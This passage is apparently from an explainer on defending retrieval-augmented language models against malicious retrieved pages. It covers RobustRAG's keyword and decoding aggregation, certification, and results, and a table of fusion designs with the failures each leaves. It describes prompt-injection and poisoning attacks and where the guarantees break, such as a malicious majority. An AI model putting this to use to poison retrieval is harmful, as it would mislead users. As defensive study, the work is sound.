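Suppose there are ten answers to the question of which mountain is the highest, one of them is malicious, and the threshold is three. "Everest" appears in eight honest answers, so it always survives. "Fuji" appears in none, so the malicious answer can raise its count only to one, and it never survives. "Nepal" appears in two, so the attacker can decide whether it reaches three. If no other keyword is near the threshold, the writer can receive only two lists, "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "Nepal". Xiang and colleagues run the writer on every possible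 list. If all the answers are correct, they call the result certified, which means that no attack with one page can make the system fail on that question.

This certificate covers the final writing step because the model always picks the most likely token, so the same keyword list always produces the same answer. With more than 15 undecided keywords, there are too many possible lists to test, so Xiang and colleagues count the question as uncertified.

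The second way combines the answers during decoding, the step in which a model chooses each token. The system adds the probabilities that the isolated runs give to each possible next token and normally takes the token with the highest total. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one malicious page can shrink the leading token's lead by at most 1, so a large enough lead is safe. For long answers, when the lead is small, the system uses the token the model would choose without any pages, which an attacker can't influence. The certificate again comes from following every possible answer to its end.

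These are the results for Mistral-7B with ten pages, one of them malicious:

| Test | Keywords: normal score | Keywords: certified | Decoding: normal score | Decoding: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% | 62% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% | 62% | 29% |
| Biographies, scored from 0 to 100 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

Keywords and decoding certify about the same share of short answers, and with 100 questions per test the small differences could be chance. For biographies, decoding has the higher certified score in this setting, but with Llama 2 keywords scored higher, at 46.4 against 41.6. Keywords can lose information from long answers, but they work with any model that returns text, while decoding needs token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, where the system only had to count votes, it certified 69% to 71%, so allowing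 free wording gives up a large part of the guarantee.

Certified scores describe the worst case, and the attacks Xiang and colleagues tried did less damage than that. Under prompt injection, the ordinary system's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to 5%, while the keyword version scored 72% and the decoding version 57%.

The certificate can only be computed when the correct answer is known, so it describes performance on a test set and can't be used to check whether a new answer is safe. For short answers, the score counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, even if it also contains something harmful. Benign pages with useful information must also outnumber malicious ones, and when five of the ten pages were malicious, the certified score was zero.

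### What each design prevents and leaves

A system can combine these designs because most of them act at different points between the candidates and the output. RobustRAG's running times are relative to those of a system that reads all the pages at once.

| Design | Failure prevented | Failure left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before fusion | A recognizably unsafe candidate reaches the fusor | Missed harm, harm from joined passages, harm the fusor adds | One check per candidate, some harmless content lost |
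| Write only from extracted claims | A candidate's rhetoric sways the writer | Points lost or distorted in extraction, additions from the writer's own knowledge | Extra model calls, stiffer prose |
| Copy critical passages verbatim | The writer alters a dose or drops its condition | False passages, wrong placement, warnings that nobody marked | Rules for marking passages, stiffer prose |
| Check sentences against the candidates | Unsupported additions | Inherited errors, omissions | One check per sentence, true corrections lost |
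| Check sentences against original sources | Claims that the sources do not support, including inherited errors | Omissions, errors in the sources | Access to the sources, longer checks |
| Consensus sampling | An answer that only the unsafe models favor becomes likely | Harm that the safe models share, anything added by later rewriting | Abstention, access to output probabilities |
| RobustRAG with keywords | A few malicious sources overturn a certified answer | A malicious majority, detail lost with the discarded words | 1.6 to 3.7 times the usual time |
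| RobustRAG with decoding | A few malicious sources overturn a certified answer | A malicious majority, answers with small leads | 1.2 to 2.9 times the usual time, access to token probabilities |
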